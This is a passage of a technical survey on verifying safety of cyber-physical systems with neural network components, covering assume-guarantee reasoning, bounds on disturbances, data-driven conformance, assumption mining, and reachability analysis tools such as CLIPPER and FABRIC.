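*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes five years of further work on this framework. In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur also automate the choice of where to split the system.

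### When each component relies on the other

The basic rule requires M2 to satisfy A on its own, which it often does not do in a closed loop. For example, a lane-keeping controller may steer correctly only while the car stays near the middle of the lane, and the car may stay there only while the controller steers correctly. The engineer would like to prove that M1 guarantees G1 if G2 holds and that M2 guarantees G2 if G1 holds, and then conclude that G1 and G2 always hold.

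Abadi and Lamport use a pair of components to show when this works. The first waits for a 2 and then sends a 1. The second waits for a 1 and then sends a 2. The first guarantees that it never sends a 1, assuming it never receives a 2, and the second guarantees that it never sends a 2, assuming it never receives a 1. When they are connected to each other, neither sends anything, so both guarantees hold.

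If "eventually" replaces "never", each component still satisfies its contract. The first eventually sends a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and the second eventually sends a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. But the connected pair still sends nothing, so both conclusions are false. Two cars at a junction can get stuck in the same way if each will eventually cross provided that the other does.

Induction over time explains the difference. Suppose that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each component keeps its guarantee through step k + 1 whenever its assumption has held through step k. If both guarantees have held through step k, then so have both assumptions, so both guarantees hold through step k + 1 and, by induction, at every step. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) frames the argument around the first component to break its guarantee. That component would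 have to break it before its assumption had failed, which its contract rules out. A guarantee that a message will "eventually" arrive has no first violation, because the message could always still arrive later.

The one-step delay also matters. Suppose two wires copy each other's value within the same step and have no fixed starting value. Each is always 0 if the other is always 0, yet they can both be 1 from the beginning. The message example still fails if we add a deadline. "Sends a 1 within three seconds" is a safety property, but if both components have the same deadline, both guarantees fail when it passes. Neither guarantee outlasts the assumption it depends on, so the induction can't start.

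Abadi and Lamport's general theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties but allows guarantees that something eventually happens (liveness). McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* gives a rule that extends circular arguments to liveness. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) show that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning they can't prove every true conclusion, and propose one that is both sound and complete. Judging a circular proof therefore requires knowing which rule it uses and what delay or ordering breaks the circle.

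### Contracts for neural networks

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, propose using contracts to verify systems that contain neural networks. Their example is a car that must stop at red lights. A network reads a camera image x and outputs a class, such as red or green, and a braking system acts on that class. They write the property and the contract for the rest of the car as follows, where G means "at every moment" and F<3s means "within three seconds":

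P: G(x = red ⇒ F<3s velocity = 0)

C1: G(Class = red ⇒ F<3s velocity = 0)

In the basic rule, M1 is the braking system and the vehicle, and M2 is the network. C1 doesn't involve images, so an engineer can prove it with standard tools. C1 leads to P under the assumption A that the network outputs "red" whenever the image shows a red light. The premise that is hard to prove is ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, which means that the network satisfies A.

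One difficulty is that proving properties of even simple networks is NP-complete. The other is that nobody has a formula for "this image shows a red light". A colour camera with 1,000 × 600 pixels can produce 256^1,800,000 different images, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replace A with many small contracts. A clustering algorithm groups training inputs that lie close together and share a label. Each group defines a region with centre c and radius r, and a solver tries to prove

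|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c).

They tested this step on ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft and that can run on 45 small networks. They proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong label, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong label but may give others. One region contains every input within 0.28 of a given point, measured by summing the absolute differences in the five normalised inputs. The network advises "clear of conflict" for every input in this region. If each input covers a range of length 1, the region fills at most 0.05% of the input space.

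The solver proves that the network gives every input in a region the same label. The claim that this label is correct for all of those inputs is a hypothesis, based on the nearby training examples all having that label. If a contract based on the weaker kind of region rules out only "green" for a red light, the network may still output "yellow", in which case C1 does not guarantee that the car stops.

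The contracts together imply P only for red lights whose images lie in a proved region. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the evidence conditional and propose run-time guards that detect inputs outside the proved regions and trigger a fail-safe action. They use the traffic-light car as an illustration and did not carry out the complete proof. Researchers later applied a related approach to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway.

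The network is easier to specify when its inputs are measured quantities such as gap and speed, because its contract can then be an exact formula. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety property of the whole system and derives a specification ψ for the network. A neural-network solver checks whether the network satisfies ψ, and a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) establishes that the system is safe with any network that does. Such a specification could list, for each state, the actions that the network may choose. The paper mentions only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way, by Teuber and colleagues.

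Shared quantities must also mean the same thing in both proofs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are not enough if the interface between components fails to preserve that meaning. If the perception contract defines distance from the camera and the braking contract defines it from the front bumper, the car can stop a metre too late even though each contract is correct.

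Another approach is to design the system so that the proof doesn't depend on the network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) models an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system with no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three distance readings. The median lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them, so if both are accurate to within some error, the median is too, whatever the camera system outputs.

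This argument covers the 35% of simulated situations in which both sensors operate under their rated conditions. Vin and colleagues do all their testing in the other 65%. After eight hours, they obtain a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system for as long. Both bounds hold with 99.8% confidence. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound rises from 99.61% to 99.81%.

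Combining probabilistic contracts weakens the overall guarantee. ScenicProver adds up the failure probabilities, which is safe whether or not failures coincide, so ten components with 99% guarantees give only 90% for the system. The method also leaves some assumptions unproved. Vin and colleagues assume the accuracy of the radar and the laser, as a manufacturer might specify it, and a 99% probability that full braking slows the car as expected. Their camera system is a stand-in that adds random noise to the true distance, so the 65% that they tested includes none of the errors a real network might make in rain or snow.

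## Choosing bounds for continuous inputs

A finite automaton can list every input that may come next. A real-valued signal, such as the distance to the car ahead, has infinitely many possible values, so the engineer describes the admissible ones with inequalities. The disturbance set contains the values an uncertain input may take at one step. In the two-car example, it was a single range, braking of at most 9 m/s². Most controllers read several signals over time, and a separate range for each signal is rarely enough.

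### What the inequalities have to cover

A signal bounded only by a range can jump from one end to the other between two steps. A wind model with a range of ±10 m/s, for example, admits a change of 20 m/s in a tenth of a second. To prevent this, the engineer also limits the change per step. The model then has to store the previous value, as the lever automaton stores the last position.

Signals can constrain each other. A car using all its tyre grip to brake can't swerve. The admissible values may also depend on the controller's actions. Drivers brake when the car in front brakes, and a sensor may become less accurate as the car moves away from the object it measures. The disturbance set is then a function of the state, W(x).

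### Separate ranges admit impossible combinations

Suppose a car's tyres allow an acceleration of up to 8 m/s² in any direction. If aₓ is the acceleration along the road and a_y the acceleration across it, the limit is

aₓ² + a_y² ≤ 8².

The admissible pairs (aₓ, a_y) fill a disc of radius 8 m/s². An engineer who gives aₓ and a_y separate ranges from −8 to 8 admits the whole square around that disc, and about 21% of the square lies outside the disc. At one corner of the square, the car brakes at 8 m/s² while swerving at 8 m/s². The combined acceleration is 11.3 m/s², which is 41% more than the tyres allow.

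The problem gets worse with more dimensions. With n cars, the share of combinations in which every car stays within its grip is (π/4)ⁿ, which is 79% for one car, 30% for five and 9% for ten. These percentages understate the effect on a proof, because a verifier looks for the worst case, which often lies at a corner. Ten cars give over a million corners, all of them impossible.

Separate ranges for each time step also admit combinations of values that cannot occur. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes a pendulum at rest that receives one unknown nudge, which shifts its angle by either a or −a. The next two angles are equal, so the only possible pairs are (a, a) and (−a, −a). A model that stores only the possible angles at each step also admits (a, −a) and (−a, a).

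Bounds on individual readings can allow impossible sequences, which matter when a controller compares successive readings. Suppose a controller estimates its closing speed by subtracting two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. If the sensor has a constant offset of up to 0.5 metres, the offset cancels out. But if the model lets the offset take any value within ±0.5 metres at each step, the difference can be wrong by up to 1 metre and the speed by up to 10 m/s. The verifier may then report a crash that can't happen. The engineer can avoid this by modelling the offset as one unknown constant, but the proof doesn't apply if the real offset drifts, so each added constraint needs its own evidence.

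### Physical limits

A limit based on physics holds whatever the driver intends. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, use tyre grip and engine power to predict where other road users can go. Above a switching speed v_S, they limit acceleration to a_max·v_S/v, where v is the current speed. With illustrative values of 8 m/s² for a_max and 7 m/s for v_S, a car travelling at 28 m/s can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s².

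Physical limits alone usually admit too much. If grip is the only limit, a car treated as a point can end up anywhere within ½·a_max·t² of where it would have been at constant velocity. At 8 m/s², this radius is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. A disc 72 metres across covers every lane of most roads, which leaves an automated car nowhere to go. *Don't double it* (2026) describes a similar problem with hidden road users. Early planners assumed the worst case, such as an infinitely long vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction at maximum speed, which could cause deadlock in dense traffic.

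The numbers in a physical limit also come from measurement. Grip depends on the tyres and the road surface, so the engineer has to choose a value and decide whether a high or low estimate is more cautious. In the two-car example, the cautious choice is to estimate the lead car's braking high and the follower's low.

### Traffic law and foreseeable behaviour

Rules of conduct narrow the prediction further. Set-based prediction computes every position that another road user can reach without breaking a list of restrictions, and the automated car then uses only trajectories that stay clear of those positions. Koschi and Althoff take their restrictions from physics and from an international convention on road traffic. Some of them are:

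| Restriction on other road users | What the engineer sets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration stays within tyre grip | a_max | physics |
| Speed stays below the limit times a factor | a factor of at least 1 | traffic convention |
| Vehicles do not reverse | on or off | traffic convention |
| Nobody enters a lane where others have priority | on or off | traffic convention |
| Vehicles behind the automated car, or merging in front of it, keep a safe distance | the automated car's reaction time and acceleration | traffic convention |

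The algorithm computes a reachable set for each restriction or group of restrictions, then takes the intersection. Each set contains everything that a law-abiding road user can do, so the intersection does too. Leaving out a restriction makes the prediction larger, but never unsafe. To cover areas the sensors can't see, the algorithm places imaginary road users along the edge of the field of view, gives them every admissible speed and predicts their movements in the same way. Koschi and Althoff tested the method in a BMW 7 Series and report that it is fast enough to replan 50 times a second.

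The safe-distance rule makes the disturbance set depend on the controller, because the protected area moves with the automated car. Except in some cases where the other vehicle brakes less hard than the automated car, the required distance is

v_ego² / (2a_ego) − v² / (2a) + v_ego·T,

where T is the automated car's reaction time, v_ego and a_ego are its speed and braking, and v and a are those of the other vehicle. This is the two-car formula again, but here it is a restriction on the other driver, who may not cut in any closer. The algorithm removes the protected area from the prediction, so to be cautious it has to underestimate this distance.

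Earlier predictions treated every road user separately. Koschi and Althoff's *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* added interactions between them so that, for example, the prediction no longer lets a vehicle pass through a stationary one.

The resulting guarantee is called legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Koschi and Althoff acknowledge the objection that nobody can restrict how other people behave. They reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and that most probabilistic predictions offer none. Althoff and Magdici likewise argue in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that a probability of collision can't prove a manoeuvre collision-free.

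This reply is weakest for rules that people often break. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and the model allows speeds up to 1.2 times the limit, it covers cars driving at up to 60 km/h but not one at 70. SPOT, CommonRoad's tool for this kind of prediction, drops an assumption for a road user as soon as it detects that they have violated it. The predicted area for that road user grows, which leaves the automated car less room. By then, the automated car may be committed to a manoeuvre that was safe only under the old assumption. Koschi and Althoff concede that a collision can become inevitable if others behave differently from the prediction.

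Replacing the controller does not remove this limit. *SanDRA* (2025) applies set-based prediction to a car whose manoeuvres a large language model chooses, and its guarantee also covers only road users who follow the assumed traffic rules.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also relies on assumptions about what other drivers can reasonably do, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The industry standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that such a model has to make. It does not set their numerical values, so an engineer who follows it still needs a source for the 9 m/s².

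### Enlarging a model until it covers the recordings

Recorded data can supply numbers that neither physics nor traffic law provides, such as how far a real quadrotor departs from its equations of motion. The engineer starts with a nominal model f and compares its predictions with measurements. If the sensors measure the full state x, each recorded step with control input u gives a residual

r = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k)),

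which is the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies this approach to a cart balancing a pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. The method fixes the centre of the disturbance set in advance and then scales the set to cover the recordings. The choice of centre affects the result. If the residuals run from −0.3 to 0.2, a set centred on zero needs a half-width of 0.3, but one centred on −0.05 needs only 0.25.

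The aim is a conformant model, meaning one that covers the real system's behaviour. Lützow and colleagues compare three versions of this requirement:

| Requirement | What the model has to cover | Properties that carry over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | every possible output at each time step, taken separately | safety claims about which outputs can occur |
| Trace conformance | every possible sequence of outputs | temporal-logic claims about outputs |
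| Simulation conformance | every possible sequence of outputs and internal states together | claims about internal states as well |

ConfID finds the uncertainty sets with a linear program that minimises a linear measure of the reachable sets' size, subject to linear constraints that make the model cover the recordings. Replacing this coverage requirement with another changes only the constraints.

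Reachset conformance is not enough if the signal is an input to the controller. A pendulum model that produces only the two impossible pairs, (a, −a) and (−a, a), has the correct set of angles at each step, so it is reachset-conformant. But checking a controller against this model would cover none of the sequences that the real pendulum produces. An environment model must be able to produce every real input sequence, which corresponds to trace conformance.

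*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that an engineer can check conformance for the recorded samples but can't prove it in general. For safety properties to carry over to the real system, the verification algorithm must also be at least as over-approximate as the one used to fit the uncertainty sets. A loose fitting algorithm enlarges every reachable set, which can then contain recordings that the uncertainty sets alone don't explain. If verification uses a more precise algorithm, the same uncertainty sets may be too small.

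Engineers can also combine rules with data. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) takes its traffic rules from the international collision regulations for ships and uses reachset conformance to choose the bounds in its model of other vessels' motion.

### What a record without excursions supports

A model that covers every recording so far may not cover the next one. Suppose an engineer fixes a bound, then records n independent episodes, such as separate journeys, and no signal exceeds the bound. If excursions occur in a fraction p of all episodes, the probability of recording none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000, this drops below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 episodes without an excursion therefore support, at 95% confidence, the claim that excursions occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take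 about 3 million such episodes.

If the closed loop is proved safe within the bounds and the plant model is accurate, a safety violation can occur only in an episode with an excursion, so the same figure is an upper bound on the rate of violations. This bound is weak for a large fleet, because at 10,000 journeys a day it would allow almost ten excursions a day.

The episodes also have to be independent. A five-minute recording with ten readings a second contains 3,000 readings, but they all come from the same road, driver and weather, so it counts as one episode. The claim holds only while conditions stay the same. Winter can invalidate it, and so can the automated car, if people drive differently around it than around the human drivers in the recordings.

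If the engineer sets one bound to the largest value in the data, the same 3,000 episodes are enough. Fitting more numbers takes more data. A standard result for linear and other convex programs gives about 4,700 episodes for two fitted numbers and 15,700 for ten, at the same rate and confidence. Lützow and colleagues bound the effective dimension of their linear programs and use that bound to derive guarantees for behaviour outside the recordings.

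Conformal prediction is another way to obtain a bound from data without assuming a particular probability distribution. It assumes that the order of the episodes doesn't matter, so the next one is statistically like those already recorded. The engineer gives each of n calibration episodes a score, such as the largest prediction error during the episode, and sorts the scores. The bound is the k-th smallest score, where

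k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The next episode's score stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 episodes and α = 0.001, k is 999, so the bound is the largest score.

This takes a third of the 3,000 episodes because the guarantee is weaker. The 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, the confidence that the excursion rate is below 1 in 1,000 is only about 63%. An engineer who has to defend one particular bound needs the full 3,000 episodes.

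Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with split conformal calibration, which sets aside separate data for the scores, and with a simple box around the residuals. On two simulated systems and an industrial robot, ConfID's models covered new behaviour more reliably, with similar or smaller sets.

### Stating the operating conditions

A record applies only to the conditions in which it was made, so those conditions need to be written down. Regulators call them the operational design domain. The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the manufacturer to define this domain and the vehicle to detect when it has left it. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for applicants to define operating parameters and ranges for the learned component itself. The agency also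 allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, which avoids the impossible combinations of values that separate ranges would admit.

An operating domain does not by itself define a disturbance set. For example, "a dry motorway in daylight" does not specify how hard the car ahead can brake. The engineer has to derive that limit for the stated conditions and show that the recordings used to derive it come from the same conditions.

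### Mining assumptions from a model of the system

Engineers can also start from the controller and ask which inputs it tolerates. For finite-state components, the weakest-assumption algorithm computes these inputs exactly. For real-valued signals, researchers use tools that search for a formula describing the tolerated inputs.

*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) expresses the assumption in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for properties of signals over time. For example, G[0,10](x < 3) means that x stays below 3 from time 0 to time 10. An STL formula has a robustness value for each signal, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. If x peaks at 2.4 over that interval, the robustness is 0.6.

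Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It simulates the system on random inputs and labels each input good or bad, depending on whether the output meets the requirement.
2. It picks a template with blanks, such as G[τ₁,τ₂](x < c), beginning with the shortest.
3. It fills the blanks with several combinations of values from a grid and computes the robustness of each input under each version.
4. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests, to separate good inputs from bad ones by these robustness values. If the tree isn't accurate enough, the algorithm tries the next template. Otherwise it converts the tree into an STL formula.
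5. An optimiser searches for an input that satisfies the formula but violates the requirement. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the bad inputs and resumes the search for a formula. If it finds none within a fixed number of simulations, the algorithm returns the formula.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues report three case studies:

| System | Requirement | Mined assumption | Time | Test accuracy |
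|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with inputs u₁ and u₂ | output stays between −1 and 1 | whenever u₁ is negative, u₂ is not negative for the next 5 seconds | 6,084 s | 100% |
| Automatic transmission | at most 4,500 rpm and 120 mph | throttle below 40.4281 from time 240 to 480 | 28 s | 98% |
| Fuel control | no large departure from the ideal air-to-fuel ratio | throttle angle below 61.167 from time 0 to 100 | 13 s | 100% |

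They had built the oscillator, so they knew the correct window was 3 seconds, not 5. The mined assumption is stricter than necessary, probably because the training inputs included no case in which u₂ turned negative between 3 and 5 seconds after u₁. For the transmission, an accuracy of 98% on 300 test inputs means the formula misclassifies about six. If it accepts even one bad input, it is not a valid assumption. The optimiser in the last step can also miss such inputs, so the result is a hypothesis that has been tested but not proved.

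*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* presents EPIcuRus, a tool for models in Simulink, a graphical language for designing control systems. A model checker first rules out requirements that hold or fail for all inputs. EPIcuRus then simulates test inputs, learns a candidate assumption from the passes and failures, and uses the model checker to try to prove that the requirement holds under that assumption. If the proof fails, it generates more tests and tries again.

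The tool can learn candidate assumptions with decision trees, random search or genetic programming, which starts with random formulas and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. A good assumption is sound, meaning that the requirement holds for every input it admits, and has high coverage, meaning that it admits many inputs. These goals conflict. In a benchmark with two tanks, the requirement holds if one input is below 0.58 or at least 2. Genetic programming once produced "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", which admits a few bad values just above 0.58. A decision tree produced "below 0.5655 or at least 2.0265", which is sound but excludes some harmless values.

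The developers ran each method 100 times on each of 32 combinations of a requirement and an input signal type. Genetic programming found a sound assumption at least once for 31 combinations, decision trees for 26 and random search for 22. Each method succeeded in slightly less than half of its runs. The assumptions from genetic programming had 20% more coverage than those from decision trees and 8% more than those from random search.

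The hardest case was the attitude control of ESAIL, a satellite that tracks ships. The requirement limits the torque on a reaction wheel when the satellite already points almost the right way. Together with the satellite's engineers, the researchers worked out the correct assumption by hand, an expression with ten terms that has to stay between −1 and 1. Its two largest terms give approximately

−1 ≤ 783.3·ωₓ − 332.6·ω_y ≤ 1,

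where ωₓ and ω_y are estimated rotation speeds. If ω_y is zero, ωₓ can be at most about 0.0013. If ω_y is 0.003, ωₓ can be almost twice as large. A sound assumption with a separate range for each speed has to use the lower limit throughout, so it excludes many harmless inputs. The decision trees in EPIcuRus can produce only assumptions of this kind, which is why the developers added genetic programming.

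When set to favour coverage, EPIcuRus recovered the two largest terms in most runs, but its formulas were so complex that the model checker could neither prove nor refute any of the 100 results. When set to favour simpler formulas, it produced a sound assumption in 16 of 100 one-hour runs, or about one for every six hours of computing. All 16 had less coverage than the assumption derived by hand. EPIcuRus also counts an assumption as sound if the checker finds no violation up to some time limit, so a "sound" assumption may still allow violations after that limit.

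The engineer still has to show that the bounds from physics, rules or data lie inside the mined assumption. The simulation and learning steps treat the controller as a black box, so they work for both neural networks and hand-written programs. For a neural network, the proof step needs a checker that can compute the network's outputs over a whole range of inputs.

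## Computing what a neural network controller can reach under bounded inputs

Once the engineer has bounds on the uncertain inputs, a tool can try to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop might enter while the inputs stay within those bounds. If the set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period the calculation covers. Tools for neural networks usually compute an over-approximation of this set, and the main difficulty is keeping the over-approximation small enough to prove safety.

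### What goes into the calculation

The engineer has to supply:

- the starting set, which contains every state in which a run may begin
- the dynamics, which are the equations for the plant's motion
- the network, with all its weights
- the disturbance set, whose bounds come from physics, rules or data
- the horizon, which is the number of steps or seconds to cover
- the unsafe set, which the system must avoid, or a goal set that it must reach.

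In the step equation from the first section, x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, the disturbance ε affects the plant's motion, but the network receives the exact state x. Modeling sensor error would require a separate term inside u, and for a camera that error is hard to bound.

The model must also specify when the network acts. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition between tools that verify closed loops with neural networks. In the competition's standard set-up, the plant moves continuously, while the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. One tool, immrax, instead lets the network respond continuously. Because it is checking a different system, it finds a violation in a pendulum benchmark that the other three tools verify.

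A tool can also check a network alone, by bounding its outputs over a range of inputs. Suppose a network computes u = −x, so its output lies between −1 and 1 whenever its input does. If the plant follows x′ = x + 0.5u, the state halves at every step. If the plant instead follows x′ = x + 2.5u, the same network gives x′ = −1.5x, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude by half at every step. The bound on the network's output is correct in both cases, but only the first closed loop is stable.

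### A system with one state variable

The following example is small enough to work through by hand. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, with left negative and right positive. At each step the car moves according to

x′ = x + 0.5u + w,

where w is a gust of wind that can push it by up to 0.1 metres either way. The network has two ReLU units and computes

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = −x.

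The car starts anywhere from −1 to 1, and it must stay within 1.5 metres of the middle.

The simplest calculation bounds the network first and then the plant. For x in [−1, 1], u also lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the extremes gives x′ ≤ 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, so the tool reports that the car may leave the safe region after one step.

That case requires x = 1 and u = 1 together, but when x is 1, the network outputs −1. Substituting u = −x into the plant equation gives x′ = 0.5x + w, so x′ lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. The separate calculation ignored the correlation between x and u, just as separate ranges for braking and swerving admit combinations that the tyres can't produce. A tighter bound on the network's output would not help, because [−1, 1] is already exact.

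The error also accumulates. The next step has to start from [−1.6, 1.6] and gives [−2.5, 2.5]. After ten steps the computed range is about ±69 metres, while the real car is within 0.21 metres of the middle.

### Keeping track of how the output depends on the state

The calculation that failed uses interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and highest value for each unit in the network from the ranges in the previous layer. This is fast, but it discards the relationships between units and between the network and the plant.

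Linear bound propagation keeps part of this information by enclosing each quantity between two linear functions of the input. It only needs to approximate undecided ReLUs, which are on for some inputs in the range and off for others, because the rest of the network is already linear.

In the lane example both ReLUs are undecided. For x between −1 and 1,

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 and ReLU(x) ≥ αx,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Combining the two bounds gives

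u ≤ (1 − x)/2 − αx

x′ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)·x + 0.35.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.1 − 0.5α. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, but α = 0 gives 1.1 while α = 1 gives 0.6, which is exact. Tools therefore adjust these slopes automatically to tighten the bound. The lower bound on x′ works the same way.

Each calculation in the table runs over several steps, with the range from one step as the starting range for the next. The table gives the largest distance from the middle, in metres.

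| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and plant bounded separately | 1.60 | 2.50 | 8.91 | 69.0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 (exact here) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With α = 0, the calculation proves safety for five steps and then fails, although the real car keeps getting closer to the middle. An engineer who saw only this failure might wrongly conclude that the gusts were too strong and tighten the bound on w.

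Zonotopes are another way to keep the correlations. A zonotope describes a set with shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, x = e₁ and w = 0.1e₂. The tool approximates each undecided ReLU by a linear term plus a new symbol for the error, which leads to

x′ = 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ − 0.125e₃ + 0.125e₄.

Adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives a range of ±0.85, the same as linear bounds with α = 0.5. Because e₁ stands for the starting position wherever it occurs, its contributions from the plant and the network partly cancel. Every step adds symbols, so tools merge some of them to save memory, which makes the set larger. The competition tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of symbols and so can describe curved sets.

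Many plants also have nonlinear equations. For these, a Taylor model represents each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, if an angle θ stays between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, a tool can replace cos θ with 1 − θ²/2 and an error of at most 0.0000042. If θ can range from −1 to 1, the error bound for the same polynomial is about 0.042, roughly 10,000 times larger. This is one reason a proof that works for a small starting set may fail for a larger one. CROWN-Reach, another competition tool, uses Taylor models for the plant and linear bounds for the network. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

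The shape a tool uses to store the set between steps can also cause errors. Suppose the reachable set is a square and the dynamics rotate it by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. If the tool keeps only the box, the area doubles at every step, and after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. This wrapping error occurs even if the tool calculates each step exactly.

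### Splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose

A tool can also divide a failed check into smaller cases. If it splits the lane example at x = 0, each ReLU is either on or off throughout each half. The network is then linear in each half, so linear bounds give the correct range of ±0.6.

Splitting helps the interval method too, but more slowly. With 20 equal pieces it gives ±0.65, and with 200 pieces ±0.605. Twenty pieces per state variable make 160,000 pieces for four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve, so tools have to choose carefully where to split.

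Branch and bound makes these choices step by step. The tool computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats this on each part. The property is proved once it has been proved on every part. Tools that check networks alone have long used this method, splitting either the input range or an undecided ReLU.

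CLIPPER, the tool whose cruise-control result appeared in the first section, extends branch and bound to the closed loop. Akinwande and colleagues connect copies of the network and the plant equations, one pair per time step, into one large calculation. The tool encloses the curved plant equations between linear functions, so the same bounding method can run through plant and network together. The check then proceeds as follows:

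1. CLIPPER computes a box around the reachable set at each time step. This is fast but discards correlations between steps and between state variables.
2. If the boxes do not prove the property, it computes linear bounds in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances, which keeps those correlations.
3. If these bounds are still too loose, it splits a ReLU's range or the range of a state variable. It chooses the split by estimating how much each option would improve the bound.
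4. It recomputes the enclosures separately for each part, since a smaller range allows tighter ones.

Tools that check a network alone can split only the starting range or the ReLUs. CLIPPER can also split the state at a later step, for example by whether the car is left or right of the middle after two seconds. In two tests with 96 parts each, allowing such splits shrank the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set.

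Two older tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, encode each on/off choice as a 0-or-1 variable and pass the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. On the unicycle benchmark, which uses a simple model of a car, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348, while CLIPPER took 79.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

The methods so far work forwards from the initial states, so the error can grow over the whole horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward calculation by also working backwards from the end.

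Because of disturbances, a state can have several successors, so there are two kinds of backward set. The may-set contains every state from which some disturbance leads to the target, and the must-set contains only those from which every disturbance does. In the lane example, if the target is to be within 0.3 metres of the middle after the next step, the may-set is [−0.8, 0.8] and the must-set is [−0.4, 0.4]. A car at 0.6 metres may end up at 0.2 or at 0.4, depending on the wind, so 0.6 belongs only to the may-set.

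To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC computes a forward set and a must-set. The forward set contains every state the system can reach, and possibly others. The must-set contains only states from which the system is certain to reach the goal, though possibly not all of them. The proof succeeds if the forward set fits inside the must-set. In the lane example, the forward set after one step and the must-set two steps before the goal are both [−0.6, 0.6], so the car is certain to be within 0.3 metres of the middle after three steps.

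To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, FABRIC computes an enlarged may-set for them. The proof requires that no forward set contain an unsafe state and that the last forward set lie entirely outside the may-set. A must-set would not work here because it would leave out states from which only some disturbances lead to an unsafe state.

Backward steps are harder to compute because the tool has to find the inputs that could have produced a given network output. FABRIC therefore uses them for at most a quarter of the horizon. For the unicycle it takes 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. The researchers tested three network sizes on each of three systems and compared FABRIC with the forward method alone:

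| System | Forward method alone | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart on a spring | 2 to 3 s | 10 to 17 s | 6 to 9 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 261 to 385 s | 260 to 409 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 7,350 to 10,659 s | 3,459 to 4,182 s |

A single forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle but takes about twice as long on attitude control. Working backwards is therefore worth trying when the forward calculation is slow, but it does not always save time.

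### Turning the network into a finite model

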